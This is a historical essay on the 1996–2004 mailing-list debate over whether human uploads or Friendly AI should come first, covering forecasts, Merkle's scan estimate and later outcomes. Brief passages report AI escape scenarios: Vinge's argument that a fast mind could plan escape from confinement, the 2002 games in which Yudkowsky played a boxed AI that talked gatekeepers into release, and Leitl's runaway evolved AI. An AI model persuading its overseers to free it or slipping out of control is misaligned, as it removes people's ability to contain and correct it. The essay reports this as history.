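# Uploads or Friendly AI first? The debate on the Extropians and SL4 mailing lists, 1996–2004

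## The mailing lists, the people and the terms they used

Between 1996 and 2004, transhumanists on two email lists, Extropians and SL4, argued over which of two hypothetical technologies should come first, uploads or Friendly AI. Transhumanists hope to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and lifespan. An upload is a human mind running on a computer that emulates the brain the mind came from. Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence whose designers have given it goals that stay benevolent while it improves itself.

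Yudkowsky and, from July 2000, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence argued for the AI-first position, that people should build a designed AI before attempting uploading, because uploading was too slow and too hard to wait for. Supporters of the upload-first position argued that people should move their minds into computers before any AI surpassed human intelligence. They included Eugen Leitl and the position's most persistent advocate, who posted as den Otter. Both camps expected smarter-than-human minds to appear within decades, and both thought the first such mind might determine what happened to everyone else.

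### The Extropians list, SL4 and the Singularity Institute

The philosopher Max More wrote the principles of extropianism, a strain of transhumanism. Extropians looked forward to long lives, fast computers and molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build objects atom by atom and can copy themselves). Their organisation, the Extropy Institute, opened its email list in 1991. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), subscribers over the years included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks.

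Yudkowsky was 17 when he announced two web pages to the list in November 1996. In the announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), he offered readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By the spring of 1999 he wanted a more practical forum. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, reported three recurring complaints about Extropians: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. His new Singularitarian list admitted members only with his approval, though he would relax the standards for "any random millionaire" with an interest. He barred philosophy, ethics and general debate about the future, and sent anyone who wanted them back to Extropians. When the argument about uploading broke out that summer, it broke out on the older list. (The charter has the Singularitarian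 list opening on "Sunday, March 11th, 1999". The covering message of 5 April gives 11 April, which was a Sunday, so March is evidently a slip.)

SL4 came next, with its first message on 6 February 2000, according to the wiki Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for grading ideas about future technology by how shocking people would find them. He held that most people could not think coherently about ideas too many levels beyond what they already knew. One early subscriber remembers, in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, that Yudkowsky split SL4 off from Extropians so that people could discuss the top-level ideas coherently. SL4 had a moderator and a narrower remit than Extropians. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a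 "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics.

The two lists still stayed close. SL4 held its first live chat on the Extropy Institute's server, and SL4's chat page mentioned "considerable overlap" between the regulars of the two chat rooms. In *Making HAL Your Pal*, Arctic Fox (2001) referred Extropians to SL4's archive for recent discussion of self-improving AI. But the upload dispute did not move to SL4 immediately. Its longest exchange of 2000 began on Extropians about five weeks after SL4 opened.

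Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute as a nonprofit in Georgia on 27 July 2000. They wrote in a tax filing that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Brian Atkins was an Extropian. A year earlier, aged 25, he had told the list that he would like to get into space before the Singularity, or at least send an uploaded copy of himself, and observe the outcome from afar. In September 2000 Natasha Vita-More, a leading figure in the Extropy Institute, asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to do research on the Singularity or to exercise a belief system. Yudkowsky answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence", which Atkins (2000) quoted with approval in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal...*.

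The institute had few resources. In its first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, Emerson (2004) sought matching donors for a $10,000 appeal to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary, and reported that the team meant to build the AI had two confirmed members. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013 and still exists.

### Vinge's two roads

Both camps took much of their picture of the future from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create entities of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected these entities to speed up progress and create still more intelligent minds on a shorter time scale, until every existing model of human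 affairs failed. He called this event the Singularity. On the lists, the word usually meant only the creation of greater-than-human intelligence.

Vinge listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: intelligent computers, networks that "wake up" together with their users, very intimate interfaces between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He contrasted AI with what he called intelligence amplification (IA), which means making existing humans smarter. His examples of IA ranged from projects any computer science department could try, such as chess tournaments for human-program teams, to electrodes in the brains of developing animal embryos. He thought IA was very likely easier than AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Building on that ought to be easier than first working out what people are and then constructing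 a machine that is all of it.

Vinge was much less sure that intelligence amplification (IA) was safer. He had hoped to find a clearly safer approach to the Singularity in IA, and admitted that he had not. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He also thought that millions of years of evolution had made humans treat competition as deadly, and that a creature built from nothing might turn out more benign than "one based on fang and talon". Upload advocates could therefore cite his view that IA was easier, while Yudkowsky's side could cite his worries about human nature.

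Vinge's distinction between weak and strong superhumanity also mattered to the later argument. Weak superhumanity is a mind of human quality that thinks very fast, while strong superhumanity is different in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of high-speed dog thought would add up to any human insight. He doubted that anyone could imprison even the weak sort, since a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers has years to plan an escape for every few minutes of theirs. He also thought prohibition futile, because advances in automation are so useful that banning them only ensures that someone else gets them first. He thought people could still choose the initial conditions. The best outcome he could ask for was for humans to become their own successors, though he wondered how much fellow-feeling a mind that had grown for long enough could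 keep with the person it had started as.

List members also borrowed terms from Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992). In the novel, a Power is a mind vastly beyond human level, and the Blight is a malevolent Power that overruns whole civilisations. Extropians used "Power" for any such mind and "Blight" for a runaway AI that destroys everything else.

### Hanson's upload world

Hanson, a member of the lists, published an essay on uploading, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), in the magazine *Extropy*. He thanked Vinge, More and the programmer Hal Finney, among others, and noted that many of the discussions behind the essay had taken place on the Extropians list.

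Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, supposes that designing intelligence may be among the hardest design problems, so that computers match the brain's raw power well before anyone can program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscience might advance just far enough to model the brain's small parts (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), each with a limited range of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours. Technicians could then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every part, and run a model of the whole on a computer. If the model of each part is good enough, the whole should respond to inputs as the original brain would, without anyone having to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares this to porting software, since a programmer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how it works, provided they know the language it is written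 in.

The economics follow from copying, because a new copy of an upload is a trained adult from its first moment. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who is neutral about having duplicates and will agree to a copy as long as the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If a few such lawyers exist and nobody stops them, they keep copying until fees fall to near the lowest that any of them will accept. By then a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of that one person. A shortage of money need not prevent this, because a copy can borrow the price of its computer and repay the loan from its wages.

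In Hanson's scenario, the upload population grows explosively, wages fall for both uploads and ordinary humans, and total wealth rises. Darwinian selection then changes which values are common, because the lineages that borrow, work and copy themselves for the greatest long-run return come to outnumber the rest. Soon most uploads value life even when it is hard or short. Hanson also calculates that a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall could hold a brain running about 260 times faster than ours on 16 watts, and that the body would glow in air.

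He thinks nearly everyone could gain from this. Ordinary people would need to own shares in, for instance, the firms that lend to uploads, so that investment returns make up for their lost wages. If politicians must act, they should tax uploads rather than ban them, and treating uploads as property would invite revolt. Delay would make matters worse, because hardware keeps getting cheaper while the law holds uploading back. The first few uploads would then start out fast and cheap to copy, and might fill almost every job before latecomers arrived. He therefore urges researchers to speed up the technology.

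All of this compares early uploading with late uploading. Hanson calls his scenario "rather likely", but he means the "if" in his title literally and never argues that people should try to make uploads come before AI. His reasons for haste are inequality and sudden change, not danger from machines. He treats human-level AI mainly as one of the developments that would end the upload era, and in a footnote he recommends the same financial precautions in case it arrives first. Den Otter later held that the order was a matter of survival, a view that needed an argument Hanson had not made.

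### Uploading, amplification and seed AI

By the summer of 1999 list members were using "IA" for very different things. The more modest were drugs, surgery and implants, which Yudkowsky had written about in 1996. His page "Algernon's Law" states that "any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage" and offers a practical guide to raising intelligence with existing technology. Den Otter, in a thread titled "IA vs. AI", proposed moving whole people into computers. On 5 August Yudkowsky changed the subject line. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading* (1999) he dropped the label IA and treated uploading, like nanotechnology and AI, as a technology with its own cost and arrival date.

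The separation matters because Vinge's case for IA does not carry over to uploading. Amplification can proceed in small steps, each of which brings some benefit and leaves the living brain in place. Uploading brings no benefit until someone can scan an entire brain and model all its parts, but the makers can then copy the resulting mind and speed it up. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Interesting Pieces of the Future*, told Atkins that the first human upload would already amount to "a Singularity on a silver platter", since one need only speed it up. Vinge had been more reserved in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list in September 1998. He wrote that the most conservative form of uploading yields only weak superhumanity, but that it avoids most people's arguments that machine minds are impossible.

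Yudkowsky's alternative was the seed AI, an AI that starts below human level and repeatedly improves its own design. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Vinge quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpasses people at all such activities can design a better machine, and so on. In a 2001 notice, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky defined seed AI by "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". He hoped a seed AI might become a Sysop, short for system operator, a superintelligence that would run the physical world somewhat as an operating system runs a computer and block attempts to do harm.

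CRNS stands for "current rate, no Singularity". A CRNS date is when a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and no superhuman mind sped it up. So when Yudkowsky put uploading at "2040 CRNS", he was not predicting that anyone would wait until 2040.

### The disputants

Yudkowsky wrote to Extropians as an insider. In March 2000 he still signed his messages as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology. Den Otter's affiliations are less clear. He posted from an address that began "neosapient", and Yudkowsky called the group that den Otter hoped to upload "the Transtopians". In *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, den Otter (2000) wrote that he had nothing against AIs "per se" and agreed that they lay on the same continuum as human minds.

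The two men agreed on more than their heated exchange suggests. In a message of 13 March 2000 in the thread *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky listed the beliefs they shared. He wrote that both thought it was a coin flip whether an AI would be nice or wipe everyone out. Both also thought that nobody could coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code, and that nobody knew whether such a mind would acquire motives of its own or keep the ones it started with.

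They differed over what a purely selfish person should do about it: try to upload himself, or help to design a Sysop. The answer depended on whether anyone could perfect uploading before a nanotechnology war broke out or Yudkowsky ran a seed AI. It also depended on whether members of an uploading group could trust one another any more than they could trust a machine. Two days later den Otter (2000) replied that "this pretty much sums it up". On 18 March den Otter (2000) added that personal survival was only the practical side of the dispute, and that the other side was egoism against altruism.

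Leitl, whose first name appears on the list as both Eugen and Eugene, agreed with den Otter about which should come first. A subscriber known as sayke sided with den Otter at least in resisting the Sysop. In March 2000 Yudkowsky complained that the two talked of individuality and Big Brother without addressing his main point. Writing from a Yale address, Dan Fabulich (2000) asked in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky: Both!* how anybody could outlaw AI when Yudkowsky's plan began with a programming language and a good debugger.

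The debate did become heated at times. On 1 October 2000 Yudkowsky posted two columns of names. He put himself, Hanson, Finney, Fabulich, Samantha Atkins and Darin Sunley under "GOOD", and den Otter, Leitl and J. R. Molloy under "EVIL". In *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, Emlyn (2000) remarked that the Sysop would probably produce such lists too, and added, "Bummer if you are EVIL."

### The threads in order

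- 18 November 1996: Yudkowsky announces "Staring Into The Singularity" and "Algernon's Law" on Extropians.
- September 1998: Hanson organises a discussion of Vinge's Singularity on Extropians, and Vinge replies.
- 5 January 1999: Yudkowsky, in *Major Technologies*, answers a question from the thread "Paths to Uploading" and expects a "major storm" within 15 years unless somebody succeeds quickly with AI.
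- 23 June 1999: in "Interesting Pieces of the Future", Yudkowsky and Atkins discuss the first upload.
- July 1999: in "IA vs. AI", a thread that grew out of "longevity vs singularity", den Otter proposes uploading everyone in a project simultaneously.
- 28 July to 1 August 1999: in the same thread Yudkowsky likens the first uploads to suicide volunteers, den Otter defends tests on animals and then on people, and Yudkowsky answers him within hours.
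- 5 August 1999: "Navigating nano, AI, and uploading" continues the exchange under its new name.
- 1 January 2000: Yudkowsky posts *The Plan to Singularity* to Extropians and two other lists. He marks large parts of it obsolete that September, after the institute's founding.
- March 2000: "Otter vs. Yudkowsky" reopens the argument on Extropians, with Yudkowsky setting a seed AI against the simultaneous uploading of a thousand people.
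- October 2000: "Eugene's nuclear threat", on Extropians.
- June 2001: the institute publishes *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky's book-length account of how to design a benevolent AI.
- March and July 2002: on SL4, Yudkowsky plays a confined AI that tries to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Both gatekeepers let it out.
- 18 May 2004: Emerson posts the institute's bulletin to SL4, with a short explanation of why it works on AI and not on interfaces to the brain.

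### What survives of the record

Extropians was at first a private list. Subscribers paid to join and could not pass its messages to outsiders. In June 1999 one of them, Harvey Newstrom, explained that nobody had archived the early messages. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999), who had thought the list started in 1996, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Hanson's 1994 essay gives some idea of what subscribers were saying about uploads then, but the messages it drew on are not public.

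Many messages survive from 1996 onward. Wei Dai, a subscriber to both lists, later put mirrors of them online. In 2026 a reader built a search interface for Extropians with the help of the AI model Claude. It first held about 130,000 messages, from some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, sorted by thread, author and subject. Adrian Tymes, a veteran of the old list, then pointed to the archive of its successor, extropy-chat, and the collection grew to 256,000 messages spanning 20 years. There is a gap of about a year and a half between the end of Dai's mirror and the start of the extropy-chat archive, late in the period of the upload dispute.

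The figure of 2,000 authors is a poor guide to who took part in the debate. Yudkowsky recalled in March 2000 that he and den Otter had been "trading 30K posts back and forth", and the two of them wrote most of the main threads. Because list members quoted each other line by line in their replies, much of what each man wrote also survives in the other's messages. The archive is therefore strong evidence of what a few persistent people argued, but weak evidence of what the silent majority of subscribers believed. Yudkowsky's views also changed during these years. Timelines dates his realisation that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality to between 2000 and 2003, so a message he wrote in 1999 is an unreliable guide to what the institute held in 2004.

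## Which technology was expected first

Yudkowsky's most basic objection to uploading was that it would arrive too late. In 1999 he expected nanotechnology to destroy the world unless a smarter-than-human mind appeared first. He thought AI might arrive in time but uploading could not. Den Otter doubted that the danger was so great, or that the order in which the technologies would arrive was so fixed. Leitl agreed with Yudkowsky that AI was easier than uploading, but found this alarming.

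### The dates of August 1999

In a message to the thread "IA vs. AI" on 1 August 1999, Yudkowsky expected destructive nanotechnology in 2015, AI in 2020, a single upload in 2040 and uploading for the general public in 2060. All four are CRNS dates, based on the pace of progress in 1999.

Anyone who wants a technology to arrive before nanotechnology must therefore close the gap between its expected date and 2015. The last column of the table shows how fast progress would have to be, on the simplifying assumption that the forecasts expect equal progress every year. AI researchers, for instance, had 16 years to make 21 years' progress.

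| Technology | CRNS date | Years to gain on 2015 | Pace needed from 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2020 | 5 | 1.3 times normal |
| One destructive upload | 2040 | 25 | 2.6 times normal |
| Mass uploading | 2060 | 45 | 3.8 times normal |

A destructive upload takes the brain apart to scan it. Den Otter thought a copy made from a scan would be useless to the person it came from, and he hoped for a reversible procedure that left the brain intact. He also wanted many people to upload together. Yudkowsky compared these requirements to "nondestructive-uploading kiosks at the local supermarket" and gave den Otter the 2060 date.

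Den Otter wanted uploading to come before AI as well as before nanotechnology, while Yudkowsky would count either AI or uploading as a success. Even if nanotechnology proved harmless, uploading would still have to make up 20 years on AI, or 40 years for mass uploading. Yudkowsky put his own chance of success at thirty-something per cent. He told den Otter that uploading would have to promise an enormously better future before he would consider a plan with so many extra constraints.

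The argument depends on the gaps between the dates being roughly right, so it would not be affected if every date were ten years too early. Yudkowsky explained few of these gaps. In *The Plan to Singularity* he called the numbers "best guesses" and wrote that he might someday put up a separate page on where he got them.

### Merkle's estimate

Yudkowsky attributed the 2040 date to the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, whose estimate he summarised as "Manhattan Project, one person, 2040". But the date does not appear in the body of the paper he cited, *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989). Merkle estimated that a project with about a billion dollars could map the structure of a human brain using technology that would be available in 10 to 20 years (1999 to 2009).

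Merkle proposed slicing a brain into about 70,000 sections, each a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A thousand electron microscopes would photograph each section from about 300 angles over three years so that computers could reconstruct its interior. The microscopes would cost half a billion dollars. Software would then trace every neuron and reduce it to a "stick figure" that recorded its type, branches and connections. The computing would have cost $340 billion at 1989 prices. Merkle expected computing costs to fall a hundredfold every decade, which would reduce the bill to $34 million after 20 years.

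Merkle, however, wrote mainly about the brain's structure and only briefly about its function. To run a map of that structure as a mind, researchers would also need to know how each kind of synapse and cell membrane behaves. Yudkowsky may have allowed the extra decades to learn this, but he did not say so. An upload advocate who looked up the paper could have replied that the scan, at least, might be ready before 2015.

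Merkle also thought that brain research might be a faster route to intelligence than conventional AI, because studying a system that already works might be quicker than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch. Nobody knew how long programmers would need, and he quoted Marvin Minsky's remark that the process could take 500 years or be just around the corner. But Merkle expected AI designers to use what the brain researchers learned, so his argument supports brain research without showing that uploads would come first.

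### The nanotechnology deadline

Yudkowsky took the 2015 date for nanotechnology from Eric Drexler, whom *Wired* magazine had quoted in 1995. In the plan he turned that date into a range, with a 95% chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 at the current rate, a 65% chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. News of laboratory breakthroughs and large investments then persuaded him to move the midpoint to 2010 or earlier.

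Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology would lead to war even though nuclear weapons had not. Only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, and each could retaliate against the other. A nuclear arsenal takes years and great resources to build, so rivals can notice and keep pace, and nuclear weapons cannot copy themselves. With mature nanotechnology, he argued, one person in a laboratory could go from a single working device to a complete arsenal within hours. No balance of power would deter a first strike, and too many people would be able to launch one.

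He thought such a war was far more likely than a "grey goo" accident, in which self-copying machines escape control and consume everything around them. The plan describes powerful organisations racing to develop nanotechnology weapons and then using them for blackmail or attack, while individuals try to hack into the systems or seize power.

Den Otter wrote that the dispute depended on how likely a nuclear or nanotechnological war was in the next 30 years, and how much damage it would do. There had been no nuclear war in the more than fifty years since nuclear weapons were invented, which he called "a pretty good precedent". He also argued that a machine able to copy itself without help would be advanced nanotechnology. Simpler nanotechnology would already have made spacecraft and habitats cheap, so some people would probably have left Earth by then. Those who stayed could fight back with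 "defender goo" or small nuclear weapons. He thought that many people would die but humanity would probably survive, whereas a malevolent AI would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky disagreed about both the speed and the damage. He expected almost everything Drexler had described to follow within a year of the first assembler, the basic nanotechnological machine, which would leave little time to settle space. He also thought defence was hopeless, since nobody could yet defend against nuclear weapons and nanotechnology would make the problem worse. He saw little difference between "vaporizing the Earth and just toasting it to charcoal". He wrote that an AI and a nanotechnological arsenal could do equal harm, but that "an AI can have a conscience".

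Neither man had much evidence. Den Otter's fifty years of nuclear peace are a weak precedent, because Yudkowsky argued that nanotechnological weapons would lack the features that had kept that peace. Yudkowsky's case for hurrying depended heavily on his forecast of war, but he could not describe that war in any detail. He admitted in the plan that he had difficulty visualising the descent into chaos and had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or how long each would take.

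He also worried about nuclear war, mainly because it would change the order in which technologies arrived. Survivors could rebuild a single nanotechnology laboratory much more easily than a worldwide computer network, so nanotechnology would gain on AI. He therefore counted a nuclear war as a loss even if most of humanity lived through it.

### The Plan to Singularity

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky turned the timing argument into a plan of work. Yudkowsky (2000) announced the plan in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, writing, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." The plan itself gives the same target but lists 2005 as preferable. These were the dates by which he thought somebody had to finish an AI to beat nanotechnology. He still put the most likely date for AI at 2020 CRNS.

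The earlier deadline made the race harder for every technology. With nanotechnology due in 2010, AI researchers had to gain 10 years instead of 5, which meant working at twice the normal pace. A single upload now required four times the normal pace, and mass uploading required six. Yudkowsky called it "basically impossible" for uploading to win. But he considered it worth attempting an AI by 2005, which would also have required four times the normal pace. His reasoning therefore also depended on AI being much easier to speed up than uploading. He wrote that it was, because people could easily invest in AI.

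Under the plan, a small team would write a new programming language, called Flare, and a general AI architecture, called Aicore, and volunteers would contribute to the shared code. Early versions would help human programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Yudkowsky noted that information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so he expected companies to adopt these tools and pay to improve them. An AI industry would grow up around the free code, as an industry had around Linux. Researchers could then use the improved tools to build a seed AI.

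Yudkowsky estimated that about $100,000 would start an AI project and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, while Merkle's brain map would have cost about a billion dollars. An AI project was also easier to hide. Den Otter had suggested that Luddites might attack AI research and slow it down. Yudkowsky replied that they would do more damage to uploading, because an uploading project would be harder to run over encrypted email.

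The comparison is too favorable to AI, because Yudkowsky's $300,000 would have paid for only the first steps. The plan also states that a transhuman AI would require more genius than any single breakthrough in history. Nobody knew how to get that much genius by spending money, as a rich donor could with electron microscopes. Yudkowsky thought his existing ideas might be enough to proceed, though he expected to laugh at them in five years.

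After founding the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky added a note to the plan saying that a better understanding of seed AI might allow people to build one with fewer resources. The open-source industry the plan had called for might be unnecessary, and a private research team would now build the AI in three stages.

### AI and other ways of enhancing people

Yudkowsky also gave CRNS dates for more modest kinds of enhancement: 2015 for adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality, 2020 for headbands or implants joining a brain to a computer, and 2030 for the first contributions from people modified as children. Some enhancement would therefore arrive no later than AI. He thought this was compatible with the AI-first position because he expected enhanced people to work on AI. When den Otter hoped for a breakthrough in "neurohacking" within ten years, Yudkowsky answered that he would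 then "have friends", which would improve his own odds.

He thought more powerful enhancement would come too late. The plan includes an emergency measure in which tiny devices attach to individual neurons and increase the brain's processing power. But a device that works inside a living body is harder to make than a weapon that works in the open air, so the weapons would probably come first.

If nanotechnology did arrive before AI, he wanted to have a "brute-force" seed AI already designed. It would make up for its lack of intelligence by using the very fast computers that nanotechnology would provide to search through far more possibilities. He expected such computers to be among the first uses of nanotechnology, long before anyone could operate safely on living neurons, so AI would still be ready before enhancement.

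Leitl gave more practical reasons in September 1999, when list member Robert Bradbury brought up mice that researchers had made more intelligent by altering a gene. Leitl replied that even if the technique worked in humans and won ethical approval, it would take 25 to 30 years to have a measurable effect. He added that each further improvement would take two decades, and that none of this would help people already alive.

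To build implants, engineers would have to attach something like a million wires to the brain, a soft, semi-floating organ. Leitl thought this would require nanotechnology and be difficult even then. Engineers might also need drugs to make an adult brain as adaptable as a small child's. He concluded that useful links between a brain, living or uploaded, and outside software were "much harder than building a Golem", by which he meant an artificial mind.

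Yudkowsky later became less sure of this comparison. Some years after the debate, he wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier than augmenting humans, and that an easier technique might exist.

### Whether researchers could change the order

Den Otter replied that the order was not fixed. He wrote that AI researchers had a disproportionate influence on which technology came first, and that if some of the top names switched sides, they could "quite easily" make intelligence amplification the most likely path. He accused Yudkowsky of demanding better odds for uploading while helping to make them worse.

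Yudkowsky answered that den Otter was conflating uploading with other kinds of amplification. He favoured amplification himself, but he thought the gap was "too large" for AI researchers to make uploading the most likely path, however many of them switched to it.

Den Otter had found a weakness in the argument. Yudkowsky meant to move the AI date by at least ten years through his own and his supporters' efforts, so he could not just assume that the uploading date was fixed. AI researchers also had skills that uploading needed. Merkle had identified image analysis as the most challenging problem in mapping a brain automatically, because a computer would have to recognise the outline of each neuron in the photographs. Computer vision specialists could have worked on that problem.

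But in doing so they would also have been improving AI. And den Otter's plan required the best-known researchers to leave the field and nobody else to take their place, which is why Leitl later proposed a ban on the most dangerous AI research.

### Spare computing power

Yudkowsky's other argument about timing relied on computing power rather than dates. In an online chat, Leitl had sketched a scenario in which millions of people were uploaded. In June 2002 Yudkowsky asked how the world could have enough computing power for that when nobody had built an AI with the computing power "just lying around in the basement". He wondered whether Leitl was imagining a world government that controlled every computer and outlawed networks, and added that even this would not work.

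The argument is that uploading and AI both require computing power, but AI requires less. By the time computers are cheap enough to run millions of emulated brains, many people will own machines powerful enough to run an AI. Upload advocates then have to explain why none of those people built one first.

Leitl had already supplied most of the reasoning. In the 1999 message about implants, he wrote that by the time engineers could build them, they would also be making computers the size of buildings, and that "Somebody is surely going to do something with all that computer power." He returned to the subject on 1 May 2001, when Damien Broderick, an Australian writer on the Extropians list, asked him what it would mean to be "ready".

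Leitl replied that hardware was improving much faster than the software people wrote for it, so a growing share of the world's computing capacity was going to waste. He expected molecular electronics and reconfigurable chips (which can change their own circuits) to widen the gap. Soon, he predicted, a fast worldwide network of powerful machines would be running "buggy, bloated pieces of man-made code". Somebody would then find a Darwinian method of producing programs, in which the computer generates variations and keeps the ones that work best. This method could use the hardware far more efficiently than human programmers did, and its inventor might breed an AI with it. If the AI got into the network, by accident or on purpose, people would soon lose control and might die as a side effect of its growth.

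Leitl thought that uploading was much harder because the brain has no clean design that an engineer could extract and rewrite. The makers of the first uploads would have to copy the brain's anatomy and simulate its neurons in fine detail, so the uploads would be slow and use a lot of power. An evolved AI would fit its hardware closely because it had developed on it. Leitl estimated that it would outperform an upload on the same machine by "many orders of magnitude." Researchers could eventually find a more compact way to represent a brain, but they had very little idea how.

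Leitl and Yudkowsky agreed that AI was easier than uploading, but disagreed about how it would arise. Leitl had written in 1999 that AI coded by humans would "never become relevant". He expected AI to emerge through evolution, without anyone designing its goals. If he was right, the fact that AI was easier did not favour Yudkowsky's project in particular, since a careless experimenter could also produce it first.

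The weak point of the argument is the step from having enough computing power to having an AI. Hanson's 1994 scenario depends on a long delay between the two. If there were such a delay, the spare machines in people's basements would not be enough to build an AI, and uploading could come first.

Yudkowsky's own plan gives this view some support, since he wrote that a seed AI would need much brilliant, original design, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. The argument is much stronger if an automatic process can turn hardware into intelligence, as Leitl believed. Yudkowsky allowed for something similar in his brute-force seed AI, but left open whether brute force could reach human-level intelligence.

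### Brain science and brain-like AI

People around the Singularity Institute later applied the argument about prerequisites to neuroscience. By then many of them would have preferred uploads to come before AI, as did participants at workshops held after one of the Singularity Summits, the institute's conferences. But researchers would probably learn enough about the brain to build an AI that borrowed some of its methods before they knew enough to reproduce a particular person faithfully. This "neuromorphic" AI would have neither a human upbringing nor accurate copies of human emotions.

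This version is more troubling for the upload-first position than the one about computing power, because the half-finished brain science would come from the upload project itself, whereas spare computers exist whether or not anyone works on uploading. Faster progress towards uploads could therefore bring forward what their advocates feared. Merkle had already expected a deep understanding of natural brains to influence AI design strongly, although he saw this as a benefit.

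The argument does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. A project might learn to copy neurons accurately while learning little about the principles behind them, as in Hanson's comparison with porting software. A designed AI also carried its own risks. The useful comparison is between the danger of pursuing emulation and the chance that somebody solves Friendly AI before other AI projects succeed. At least one critic complained at the time that nobody had made this comparison.

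### How the forecasts turned out

Nobody had built self-copying nanotechnology by 2010 or 2015, and the war that Yudkowsky expected to follow it has not happened. In *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025), a persistent critic of Yudkowsky, lists among his failed predictions that nanotechnology would suddenly emerge and kill everyone by 2010. This slightly overstates the plan, in which 2010 was the midpoint of his estimate for the technology, not a date for human extinction. But he did write that, without intervention, his projection ended with nanotechnological weapons destroying the world. Den Otter was right to doubt the deadline, but his argument about defences remains untested.

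Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before uploading. By late 2026 AI systems could do much of the work of skilled programmers and mathematicians, while nobody had uploaded a person or an animal. If he meant an AI that improves itself far beyond human level, his 2020 date was too early. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it. The scenario is intended as a recommendation, not a prediction.

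The AI that arrived, the large language model, differs from what either man had described. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of human writing, using an automatic procedure that adjusts billions of internal settings, whereas Yudkowsky had planned to design an AI's thinking by hand. Leitl came closer, because he expected an automatic process running on abundant hardware to produce programs that people could not have written. However, he was wrong to expect that process to be mainly evolutionary. Developers also did not have to wait for detailed brain scans, although neuroscience inspired the original idea of artificial neural networks, as Merkle noted in 1989.

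It is too early to judge the 2040 date for the first human upload. The most thorough recent survey of the field, the 175-page *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, covers five species, from a worm with about 300 neurons to humans with 86 billion. A companion article, Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, considers the first human brain emulation likely in the next few decades but not in the next few years, so an optimist could still hope for 2040.

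Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, reported in December 2025 that no validated working model existed of any brain, including those with only a few hundred neurons. Merkle could already cite a complete reconstruction of a nematode worm's nervous system in 1989, but more than 35 years later nobody had turned such a reconstruction into a model that demonstrably behaves like the animal. Carboncopies now considers building and validating models to be the main obstacle, ahead of collecting data. Leitl had expected trouble at this stage, because the brain has no clean design to extract.

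Mapping a large brain is also still very difficult. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites a Wellcome Trust projection that mapping the mouse brain would take about 15 years and cost $10 billion. A mouse has some 70 million neurons, roughly a thousandth as many as a human. Merkle had hoped to map a human brain for $1 billion, so the projected cost per neuron is more than ten thousand times what he had hoped.

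Much of the expense has come from checking the computer's work. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo, reports that experts on a project that mapped one cubic millimetre of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting errors in the automatic tracing. At that rate, a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours.

AI is now quickly reducing the time this takes. According to Asimov Press, a Google Research tool called PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of brain tissue per hour. At that rate, a brain of the size Merkle assumed would take roughly 20 billion hours, which is still an enormous amount but much less than 300 billion. Yudkowsky calculated each CRNS date as if none of the other technologies had arrived. The 2040 date no longer fits that assumption, because AI has arrived early enough to help with uploading.

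On his website, Yudkowsky describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete", which includes the estimated CRNS dates and the plan.

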